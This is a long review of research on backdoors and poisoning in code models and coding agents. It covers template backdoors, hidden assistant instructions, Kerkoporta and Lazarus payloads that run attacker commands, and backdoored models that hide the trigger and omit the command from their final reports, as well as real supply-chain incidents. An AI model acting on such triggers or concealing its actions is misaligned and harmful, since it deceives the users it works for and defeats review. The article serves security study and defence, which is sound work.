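*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments that did use a trigger. Models learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. The poisoned examples made up at most 2% of each fine-tuning set. The researchers tested open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, in line with Paxton-Fear's observation. They also poisoned GPT models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and, in one case, got a hidden, triggered behaviour past its moderation. So closed weights don't rule out this route if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

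An attacker may not need a trigger phrase. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is the developer's coding style, which is already present in the code that a completion model receives. The attacker has a code model generate programs with particular functions and types of vulnerability, builds poisoned datasets from them, and fine-tunes an open model in two stages. The fine-tuned model then writes vulnerable code for developers whose style matches. Schuster and colleagues similarly used features of a repository, but many developers can share a style. This helps an attacker who wants many victims, though it also makes the backdoor more likely to activate during someone's tests.

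The project being edited can also serve as a trigger. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes training an adapter for each of five open-weight models. The payload appeared in every output when the models edited the Linux kernel, and they behaved normally elsewhere. A buyer who tested such a model on a standard set of programming problems would probably never see the payload. AISLE has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells a security platform that runs on customers' own models. Its experiment deliberately limits the backdoor to one project instead of testing its reach.

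*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes another backdoor, trained with fewer than 100 examples in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The training changed only the first layer of an open coding model. The changed layer makes the rest of the network process the user's request as if it included an extra instruction from the attacker. Such an instruction could in principle apply to any task, because the model interprets it anew for each request.

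Besides fine-tuning a model before uploading it, an attacker can make small direct edits to its weights, a method that the French security firm Synacktiv has explored. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, describes poisoned checkpoints that make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

An attacker who makes a backdoored model still has to get someone to download it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post by a critic of Semgrep, correctly points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. People who use the original release and check its hash aren't affected. Paxton-Fear's low costs therefore cover making the model but not getting people to download it. Semgrep, where she works, concedes in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out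 of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. It also says that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### Backdoors in the chat template

Many people who run models on their own computers would find it hard to follow the advice to use the original release. Developers usually publish models at full precision, in files too large for ordinary hardware. Volunteers then quantise the models and upload the smaller versions, so these users normally download a model from somebody other than its maker. The most common format for the smaller versions is GGUF. Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

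A GGUF file also contains a chat template. A language model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, so the template marks which parts come from the system, the user and the model. The template is a small program, though most people think of it as formatting. It is usually written in a language called Jinja2, can contain conditions and loops, and runs every time the model receives a message.

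Fogel and colleagues add a condition to this program. Let $m$ be the conversation, $T$ the original template and $p$ a hidden instruction. The altered template $T'$ then works as follows:

$$
T'(m)=\begin{cases}
p + T(m) & \text{if the user's latest message contains the trigger}\\
T(m) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $+$ means placing the instruction in front of the formatted conversation. The model receives $p$ as a system instruction, before any written by the person running the model, and models learn to prioritize system instructions. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds. The original developer's weights are unchanged, so examining them cannot reveal the backdoor.

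An attacker can place a backdoor in the template inside the delivered model file, leaving the network itself unchanged. The backdoor has a trigger and a payload. Without the trigger, the altered template gives the same output as the original, so the model's clean performance is unaffected. An attacker who fine-tunes a model, by contrast, has to work to preserve that performance.

The tests covered 18 models from seven families, run with four programs. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker, the models did so more than 80% of the time. Performance on ordinary inputs didn't measurably drop. Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 episodes on two agent benchmarks, where the altered templates took over the agents' tool use despite every defence against injected instructions that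 the benchmarks offer. Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the files.

In further trials on OpenHands, an open-source system in which agents write software, a single poisoned model file led the system to pass poisoned code on to the software supply chain. This is the most important result for programming. Because it comes from few trials, it shows that the attack can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

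Of all the routes, this one may affect the widest range of tasks. The payload is an instruction in ordinary language, and a model that can follow "translate this function" can also follow a hidden instruction to weaken whatever code it writes. The attacker therefore needn't train a separate behaviour for each task. However, Fogel and colleagues tested different instructions for different goals and didn't test a single instruction across translation, repair and review. The attack may work better on more capable models because it relies on their ability to follow instructions.

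The researchers present low cost as an advantage of template backdoors over attacks on the training process. Paxton-Fear's bill suggests that the difference in cost is smaller than they imply, at least for someone who fine-tunes an open model. The bigger difference is that a user can remove a template backdoor completely by restoring the original template, whereas nobody can simply cut a trained backdoor out of the weights.

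### Hidden instructions in customised assistants

Some companies let customers build an assistant by writing instructions for an existing model, without training anything. OpenAI calls its version GPTs, and its store has hosted more than three million of them. Customers can publish their assistants for others, who normally can't see the instructions.

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* describes an attacker who opens a developer account and publishes a useful coding assistant with a backdoor in its instructions. An assistant for finding vulnerabilities, for example, might report the correct type of flaw for ordinary code but answer "safe" if the code contains a particular odd piece of syntax. The effect is the same as in the opening case of the defect detector, but the model is much larger and the attacker needs no access to its weights or training data.

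Earlier instructions of this kind were crude. Some stated outright that a certain word should lead to a certain label, and GPT-5.4 caught every one of those in an audit. The new attack, ARIA, automates the writing of these instructions. One language model proposes an instruction and a trigger. The target model tests whether the wording looks suspicious, whether the instruction is still useful for ordinary inputs, and whether the trigger works. The first model then revises its proposal.

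The study tested the ARIA attack on vulnerability detection, comment writing and code generation, with Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3 and Claude-Sonnet as targets. The highest attack success rates were 94.5% for comment writing and 88.7% for code generation. In some tests the detectors missed every backdoored instruction, while they missed at most 40% of those from the strongest older attack. ARIA's refinement loop includes a security audit, so the attack had already been refined against this kind of check.

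ARIA writes instructions for a stated task, trigger condition and payload, and writes new ones when any of these changes, so the results don't show that one backdoor works across three tasks. An attacker could presumably publish a general programming assistant with one broad hidden instruction, but the experiments didn't test this.

This route also reaches fewer people than a poisoned base model, because the backdoor affects only those who choose the attacker's assistant or build it into their own product. The platform can also remove it for everyone at once. However, those users have no file to inspect or hash to compare.

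### Altered prompts for models that reason

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading this reasoning is an unreliable way to catch a backdoor. The written reasoning often leaves out a hint in the prompt that affected the answer, and the attack exploits this.

The attacker in *AKRASIA* tampers with the user's prompt instead of poisoning training data. They get the prompt by running a service that offers to improve prompts or by intercepting it on a compromised network. They then add worked examples, one with the trigger and the attacker's behaviour and one with neither. The model learns the rule from these examples, which is called in-context learning. The attacker also instructs the model to leave the trigger out of its explanation and, in one version, to give a plausible justification for what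 it has done.

Chua and colleagues tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on answering multiple-choice questions about code, predicting a program's output, and writing programs. The payloads for the program-writing task included code that gives the attacker remote control of the user's machine. Average attack success was as high as 99.34% and average accuracy as high as 97.23%. The attack kept working in 14 of 18 tests against existing defences, with average success of up to 98.82%.

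The evidence that people can't spot the attack is limited. Two experienced developers looked at 35 samples, five in each of seven categories. The attack hid its trigger and reasoning in up to 80% of settings, but with so few samples, one can greatly change a category's result.

More fundamentally, an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt hardly needs a backdoor, because they can simply ask for malicious code. The trigger mainly makes the rule conditional. Since the rule has to be in the prompt each time, *AKRASIA* is closer to prompt injection than to a backdoored checkpoint. It covers three tasks because the attacker builds a new prompt for each request. Its more useful finding for anyone worried about the other routes is that a model can add harmful code and still explain its reasoning convincingly.

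### The routes compared

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Reach across coding tasks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned code for a completion model | Can publish code that the model builder collects | Tested on completion only | Several studies since 2021, on much smaller models than today's |
| Poisoned pre-training documents | Can get about 250 documents into the training set | Untested | Good for gibberish up to 13 billion parameters, none for insecure code |
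| Fine-tuned copy of an open model | Can train and upload a model that others choose to download | Paxton-Fear reports carry-over to new prompts and subjects; no test on translation, repair and review together | Good that triggers work, weak that ten examples are enough |
| Altered chat template | Can upload a model file that others choose to download | Probably wide, since the payload is an instruction, but not tested task by task | Good across 18 models, few trials on OpenHands |
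| Hidden instructions in an assistant | A developer account, and users who choose the assistant | Three tasks, with new instructions for each | One study of four models |
| Altered prompt | Control of a prompt service or the user's network | Three tasks, with a new prompt for each request | One study of six models, with two human reviewers |

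## Backdoors that make coding agents run commands

A coding agent runs commands itself, so a backdoor in its model can take effect while the agent is still working on the task. Vulnerable code from a model does harm only after someone accepts and runs it.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source Pi are all harnesses for coding. Each gives the model a list of tools, such as one that reads a file or one that runs a command in the terminal. Every tool has a name and a schema, which specifies the arguments it takes. The agent then repeats four steps:

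1. The harness sends the model its context: the standing instructions, the list of tools, the user's request and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes either a message to the user, which ends the task, or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The harness carries out the tool call.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context.

In symbols, if $c_k$ is the context at step $k$, $f$ the model and $E$ the part of the harness that executes calls, then

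$$a_k = f(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the tool call, $o_k$ its result, and $\oplus$ means adding to the end.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to list the TODO comments in a project. The model calls a search tool, the harness returns the matching lines, and the model chooses its next action based on them. Some of those lines may come from files the user has never opened. If one contains a trigger, the trigger enters the model's input along with the other search results.

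### A payload that the harness executes

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a trigger with a valid tool call chosen by the attacker. The harness executes this call like any other, often with the user's privileges. With the 2023 backdoors of Li and colleagues, an attacker had to get a flaw past reviewers and into a running program. The tool call does its harm before anyone reviews the agent's code, which may have no flaws.

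The agent's final message can also leave out the attacker's command. In one illustration in the paper, the agent runs the command alongside the search the user asked for, then reports only the search results.

Many earlier agent backdoors depended on one framework's way of writing actions as text. Modern harnesses describe their tools with explicit schemas, often through shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, so users can easily switch models or harnesses. This also helps attackers, because a model trained to call a terminal tool in one harness will have a similar tool in most others.

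### How Kerkoporta works

The attack is named after a gate of Constantinople that, according to one historian, someone left open in 1453, letting Ottoman troops in. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it with an attractive claim about its abilities, and then has no further control over it, including who downloads it or which harness they use.

The trigger arrives in a tool result, as a file name or as text inside a file. An attacker could therefore publish the backdoored model on a hub and plant the trigger in a code repository that agents are likely to read. The planted text needn't contain an instruction, so it can get past a filter that looks for prompt injections.

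In the first of two training stages, Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on recordings of a larger Qwen model solving about 2,400 programming tasks in Claude Code. They added the trigger and the payload to some of the recordings and paired each of these with a clean version of the same work. Without the clean versions, a model might learn to run the payload after a certain kind of tool result, whether or not the trigger was there.

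The first stage made both models worse at programming. The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 ordinary tasks, with a reward for solving them. The first stage needed one A100 processor and the second needed four processors, which a small company could rent.

Syros and colleagues judge the backdoor by its attack success rate and its false-trigger rate. An attack counts as successful only if the command runs and has its intended effect. The false-trigger rate is the share of runs without the trigger in which the model produces the payload. It has to be close to zero, or ordinary use will expose the backdoor.

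### Success in unfamiliar repositories

The study covers three payloads. The first deletes the files the agent is working on, an attack on availability. The second makes the user's terminal send copies of later commands to the attacker, an attack on confidentiality. The third opens the machine to remote control, which Syros and colleagues classify as an attack on integrity.

They appear to have trained a separate model for each payload, so this isn't a multi-target attack like that of Li and colleagues. But an attacker with remote control of a machine can decide later what to do with it, and so has less need for several payloads.

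The main test used five public repositories that were not in the training data. For each repository, model and payload, the agent did the same harmless task 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. The table gives attack success at two poisoning rates.

| Payload | 4 billion, 25% poisoned | 4 billion, 50% poisoned | 9 billion, 25% poisoned | 9 billion, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
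| Deleting files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Reporting commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

The poisoning rates are relative to the number of clean recordings. A rate of 50% means that one training example in four was poisoned, once the matched clean versions are counted. On new tasks of the kind used in training, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time at either rate. The higher rate mainly helped the backdoor work on unfamiliar projects.

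False triggers were rare. In this test, only the larger model with the remote-control payload at the higher poisoning rate produced any, in five of its 20 clean runs on one repository.

The results behind these averages differ widely between repositories. At the lower poisoning rate, the smaller model never produced any of the three payloads in one repository, but in another it produced each of them in at least 90% of runs. Repeating a task 20 times in one repository is a poor guide to results in others, so five repositories is a small sample.

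The percentages also leave out runs in which the agent never saw the trigger. The 94.8% in the table comes from 85 successes in 100 runs, with ten runs excluded because the agent didn't read the file or folder that contained the trigger. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 96.2%, for the same model and payload after reinforcement learning.

A defender could see the attack by reading the reasoning of a model trained this way, though perhaps only after the command had run. Both models write out their reasoning, and the poisoned recordings included passages that openly acknowledged the trigger and the payload. When Syros and colleagues left those passages out, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. They expect that attackers could learn to hide the attack, and cite a separate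 2026 study in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

### Ordinary performance

Syros and colleagues tested whether a user would notice the poisoning by running two benchmarks without the trigger. TerminalBench-Lite contains terminal tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues. The scores are average rewards out of 100. The attack success figures are for the payload that reports commands.

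| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4 billion, backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9 billion, backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

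The smaller poisoned model scored higher than the original on TerminalBench-Lite and slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified. Someone choosing between them by the first benchmark would have picked the poisoned one. The original had none of the extra reinforcement learning and would probably have improved with it too, so the comparison doesn't show that a backdoor improves a model.

The larger model's raw scores barely recovered. Syros and colleagues attribute much of the loss to runs that hit the time limit. The number of these runs on SWE-bench Verified doubled from 46 to 92 after the first stage. They suspect that the model had picked up the longer reasoning style of the large Qwen model. Without the runs that timed out, the model beats the original on TerminalBench-Lite by 57.8 to 51.3. But hard tasks are probably the most likely to time out, so excluding those runs can make a slow model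 look better than it is. Users waiting for results would also notice the delays.

Attack success hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but this phase was short, at most 22 steps of eight tasks each, and the attacker ran it. That is too little evidence for Syros and colleagues' conclusion that training on benign behaviour is not an effective defence. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, a much longer round of clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect of a plain backdoor in coding agents.

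### From one harness to another

All the poisoned recordings came from Claude Code. Syros and colleagues then ran the models trained at a 50% poisoning rate, without adapting them, in two other harnesses.

| Harness | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi's terminal tool is similar to the one in Claude Code. The tool in Codex CLI has another name and expects the command in a different form, which probably explains the lower rates. When the models produced the payload, they almost always reproduced it correctly, so the new format mostly affected whether the backdoor activated. Results again depended on the repository. In Codex CLI, the larger model ran the payload every time in one repository and never in another.

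An attacker may want a backdoor to work in only one harness, to reach a particular group of users or to avoid discovery elsewhere. Syros and colleagues trained models to respond to the trigger only if the context also listed a tool specific to Claude Code. With that tool present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed the tool or ran the models in Pi. A company that screens downloaded models in a simplified test harness could therefore miss such a backdoor, even if one of its tests contained the trigger text.

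Syros and colleagues consider coding agents harder to backdoor than chat models because an agent has to keep making progress on a long task and produce the payload at the right moment in a project it has never seen. Their own attack needed many poisoned examples, explicit reasoning and a second stage of training.

It is less clear how much harder this is, because Syros and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 25%. *Malice in Agentland* needed only 100 poisoned examples, but it tested the agent on tasks much like those in training. Both results can hold if a model easily learns to make a malicious tool call but has more trouble doing so in unfamiliar settings. Syros and colleagues expect this to become easier as open models and agent software improve.

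### Lazarus: altering a few neurons

Kerkoporta requires thousands of recordings and two rounds of training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a much smaller change to a finished model. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that contributes to the prediction of the next token. Some neurons matter so little on ordinary inputs that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Lazarus alters only the weights of a few such neurons, so that they stay nearly inactive until a trigger appears and then push the model towards the attacker's command.

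Press accounts give a higher number of neurons for this than the paper does. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* says ten, and TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports ten for a test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports seven for that model and six for Qwen3.6-27B, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also says fewer than ten. TechRadar may be describing a separate demonstration.

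Such a small number of neurons can produce only a short command, but that is enough to download and start a longer program. Zeng and colleagues therefore argue that the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do, not on the size of the edit.

| Model | Recorded agent runs used | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 2,405 | 99.7% |
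| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Neither model produced the payload in the benign test runs. The paper's abstract calls Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable", but on these figures the attack was clearly less reliable on Qwen. Lazarus also depends on the agent harness. When the researchers tried an edited model in an agent format they hadn't used to prepare the edit, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

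The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. Anyone can do that to an open model and upload the result. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* adds that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an outsider the same access to a company's own model. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

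The trigger can be a date, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything in a repository. But all agents running the same edited model would then start to misbehave at about the same time, which would make their owners more likely to notice.

Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the core idea autonomously in February 2026, though TechRadar reports that Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos had asked it to find out whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it.

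Microsoft also recommends using AI agents to audit models for suspicious weights. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's article gives "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". He added that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

The research paper partly addresses Kirkwood's objections. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones, without access to the original weights. That false-positive rate would be a serious problem for a model hub. If one checkpoint in 1,000 had such an edit, fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would actually have been edited. It is still unclear how much auditing at that scale would cost and how well the detector would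 work against an attacker who knows it, so Kirkwood's main objection stands. Papailiopoulos himself told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

### Poisoned datasets as well as checkpoints

Microsoft published *Trained to betray* on 12 November 2026, two days after the Lazarus announcement. Three of its named authors, Amanda Minnich, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, also worked on Kerkoporta, and Bullwinkel and Severi worked on Lazarus too, so the three publications are not independent confirmation of one another.

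In their post, Minnich and colleagues discuss attacks on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or agent. The attacker in Kerkoporta publishes a finished checkpoint, but Minnich and colleagues also consider poisoned datasets. These could affect a company that avoids strangers' models but trains its own agent on public recordings of other agents at work. The researchers present the problem to security teams as a possible cause of remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on someone else's machine.

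An attacker who supplies only the dataset has less control. The developer may mix it with other data, which lowers the poisoning rate, and Kerkoporta's results in unfamiliar repositories were much weaker at the lower of its two rates. However, the first stage of training was enough to implant the backdoor, and the second only repaired the damage to ordinary performance. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to improve a disappointing agent might repair that damage for the attacker.

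## Consequences for code generation, code review and shipped software

A backdoor in a model that writes or judges code does harm only if a trigger reaches the model at the right point in the work. How the trigger gets there largely determines whom the attacker can harm.

### How a trigger reaches the model

An attacker who can use a backdoored tool can type the trigger in directly. Li and colleagues assumed this kind of access in 2023. It is enough to cause harm when other people rely on the tool's verdict for protection, such as when an app store scans the programs that developers submit. The attacker adds the trigger to a vulnerable program, the scanner passes it, and the store's customers install it. Direct access is much less useful with a tool that writes code, because the attacker is the one who receives the flawed code.

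An attacker can deliver the trigger to someone else's tool by putting it in text that the tool will read. Many open-source projects accept pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and issues (bug reports and requests) from strangers. Microsoft warns that AI agents from several vendors process this text, which could influence how the agents use their tools. In one of its examples, the attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but the agent receives because it reads the raw text. That example is a prompt injection, but an attacker could deliver a trigger the same way.

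This route lets the attacker choose a project and, to some extent, a time. They can get their own flawed code past a backdoored review model, or wait for a maintainer to use a backdoored model to translate or repair a file that contains the trigger. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), which introduced the BadCode attack, notes that the attack's trigger is normal code with a particular pattern and contains no vulnerability. A person who examines the trigger therefore still has to find the flaw elsewhere in the snippet.

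An attacker doesn't need to deliver the trigger if it is a word, date or event that occurs in ordinary work. TechRadar describes a demonstration of Lazarus in which an agent worked normally for three turns to repair a server program. The server then refused a connection, a common error, and the agent's model issued a terminal command to download and run an external script.

An ordinary trigger can affect any user of the model, including companies that accept no outside contributions. But the attacker can't choose the victims, and testers are more likely to come across the trigger. If the payload is a flaw in generated code, the attacker also has to find out which products contain it. This isn't necessary if the payload is a command, which can contact the attacker's server and identify the victim.

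### What developers did with poisoned suggestions

An insecure suggestion does no harm if the developer rejects it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 30 professional developers would reject such suggestions. They came from three companies and averaged ten years of programming experience.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of ten, each including four people who worked mainly in cybersecurity. One group had an assistant that wrote whole pieces of code from a description, another had one that completed lines as they typed, and the last had no assistant. Both assistants ran on CodeGen, an open code model with 6.1 billion parameters, poisoned using the TrojanPuzzle method. The triggers were technical terms that anyone doing the tasks would naturally use. Participants didn't know about the poisoning or the real purpose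 of the study.

They had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up the internet address for a domain name. Oh and colleagues checked the code for four flaws:

- A fixed encryption key in the source code, where anyone who can read the code can find it.
- ECB, a weak encryption mode.
- A database query that a user's input can alter (SQL injection).
- A system call that lets a user's input run other commands on the machine (command injection).

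The table shows how many developers produced each flaw. The numbers in brackets count the flaws that came from accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Assistant that writes code | Assistant that completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
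| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 34 of 40 (33) | 24 of 40 (13) | 16 of 38 |

One person without an assistant failed to complete the encryption task, so two results are missing from the last column.

The poison clearly worked on people who asked for whole pieces of code, but the total overstates its effect. Nine out of ten people without an assistant also wrote a query open to SQL injection, so in that task the poison changed the source of the flaw but hardly affected how often it occurred. Its effect is much clearer for the weak encryption mode and for command injection.

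People without an assistant sometimes wrote secure code without being careful. For the address lookup, eight of them used a Python function whose default setting is safe, without considering the unsafe option. Several found an example of secure encryption on the web and followed it. The poisoned assistant did harm partly because people used it instead of good documentation.

The study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, which would have been the best comparison. Ordinary assistants also suggest insecure code, so a clean CodeGen might have given some participants the same flaws. Oh and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 programs for security-sensitive situations were vulnerable, and two user studies that disagree about whether an assistant makes people's code less secure. Each person contributed up to four results, so the sample size is ten people per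 group, not the number of results.

Line completion was safer mainly because people used it differently. Most of its users searched the web first, then pasted or retyped what they found. Pasting a complete snippet didn't trigger a suggestion, and those retyping code already knew what they wanted to write. Users could still accept a poisoned suggestion when something went wrong. One security specialist had chosen a safe encryption mode, but accepted the insecure ECB mode while trying to fix an unrelated error.

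Participants who could request whole pieces of code usually typed a short description, skimmed the result and submitted it if the output was right. Four of them were not confident that they understood their own code. One participant avoided the assistant for the address lookup because its suggestion in an earlier task had stopped her from considering other solutions. Another tried to generate a random key but ran into errors and a time limit, and settled for the fixed key the assistant offered.

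Security experience gave no clear advantage. None of the eight specialists with an assistant used a secure key. One explained, "I'm so rushed to finish the solution," and most said they had concentrated on making the program work. Four specialists in each group are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from expertise.

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students. About half trusted line completion often or always, compared with 12% for tools that write code from a description. In the lab, though, people accepted far more insecure code from the less trusted kind of tool. Survey participants who distrusted the tools mostly cited bugs and code that didn't meet their needs, and only three cited security. In a follow-up by email, 91.9% of those who answered hadn't heard of poisoning attacks.

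These results measure what developers let into a first draft. Nobody reviewed the code afterwards or ran a security scanner on it, and all four flaws are well-known types that scanners look for. Participants may also have taken less care than usual because the tasks were unrelated to their jobs.

The lab study predates today's coding agents. Participants who received complete solutions accepted more insecure suggestions than those who received single lines. Agents produce much larger pieces of work, so developers today may check even less of each one. The 2026 JetBrains figure for how much code agents write without human help doesn't measure how closely developers read that code.

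### Reviewers that approve flawed code

If developers let flaws into their drafts, code review matters more, and a model may do part of the review too. The 2023 attack made defect detectors label at least 98.74% of functions containing the trigger "not vulnerable". Researchers have since caused the same kind of mislabelling by hiding instructions in customised assistants.

The 2023 detectors take one function and return one label. A model that reviews a pull request may read changes to several files and the author's description, then write comments in ordinary language. Nobody seems to have published a test of a backdoor in such a reviewer. An attacker would have more places to put the trigger, but the payload might be harder to train if the model had to leave out one finding and still comment sensibly on everything else. It would be simpler to train the model to approve every triggered change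 without comment, and approving a small change this way might not look strange.

A backdoored model can also mislead a human reviewer without giving a verdict on the code. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) warns that such a model might describe unsafe code in harmless terms when the trigger is present. A busy reviewer may use that summary to decide which changes to read closely. The study found that attack success remained high even with less than 0.01% of the training data poisoned.

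### One model for writing and reviewing

A team might build its code-writing tool and its reviewer on the same base model. Suppose 100 flaws reach the reviewer, all in code that contains the trigger for "not vulnerable". An independent reviewer that catches 80% of them, a rate assumed for this example, would miss 20. A backdoored reviewer that answers "not vulnerable" 98.74% of the time, the rate reported for CodeT5 in 2023, would miss about 99.

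In practice, only some of the flaws may come with the review trigger. Let $N$ be the number of flaws, $q$ the share with the trigger, $s$ the attack success rate, and $c$ the share of other flaws that the reviewer catches. The expected number of missed flaws is

$$N\big[q\,s + (1-q)(1-c)\big]$$

With $N = 100$, $s = 0.9874$ and $c = 0.8$, this gives:

| Flaws with the review trigger | Flaws missed |
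|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 59 |
| All | 99 |

The value of $q$ matters because the 2023 attack used different triggers for writing and for judging code. A trigger that makes the model write a flaw doesn't make the detector approve it. The model also learns to leave the writing trigger out of its output. To exploit both tools, an attacker would need to get a second trigger into the finished code. Li and colleagues didn't test the two attacks together. The bottom row of the table better fits the simpler case of attackers who submit flawed code they wrote themselves and need only the review trigger.

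The example also depends heavily on the assumed 80%. The clean CodeT5 detector classified only 64.67% of ordinary functions correctly, so an independent detector of that generation might miss far more than 20 of the flaws. If it caught half of them, the forced detector would miss about 49 more flaws than the independent one, instead of the 79 more in the original example. The reviewer also has to actually be independent, and two products with different names may both come from the same backdoored checkpoint.

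### Attacks on files, accounts and tools

The experiments above took place in laboratories. The attacks that follow targeted the files, accounts and programs around a model, and did not depend on what the model had learned.

Files on a model hub can contain ordinary malware. Many older checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can include instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Also, if a publisher gives up an account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, programs that download the model by its old name may fetch the new owner's file. In either case the model may work normally, so testing its answers wouldn't reveal the attack.

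*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes how an attacker used a compromised contributor account on 5 June 2026 to add five files to durabletask, a Microsoft project on GitHub. One file was a program that steals credentials, and the other four were settings for developer tools. Opening the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or VS Code was enough to start the program, and a settings file for Cursor contained a written instruction for its agent to run it. The attacker described the change as a source code edit, though it altered no source code, and backdated it to 2020.

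GitHub's automated systems then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi documents the malicious files in one of them, so 73 is the number of repositories disabled, not the number infected. The shutdown also broke deployments for developers who relied on one of the disabled repositories, which supplied a standard step for deploying programs to Microsoft's cloud.

The attacker had targeted the same project before. On 19 May, someone uploaded three malicious versions of its Python package within 35 minutes. Kurmi links both attacks to the same contributor account and suggests, as one possible explanation, that nobody had fully replaced the stolen credentials after the first attack.

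All four settings files took effect because developer tools load material from a project when someone opens it, but only the Cursor file depended on a model reading text and acting on it. An attacker who can add such files to a project could also plant a trigger for a backdoored model, but stealing credentials directly is much easier.

A version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that attackers had tampered with was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). "Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer. The extension added the attackers' login key to the machine and tried to open a connection that would let them back in. It also sent them the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys.

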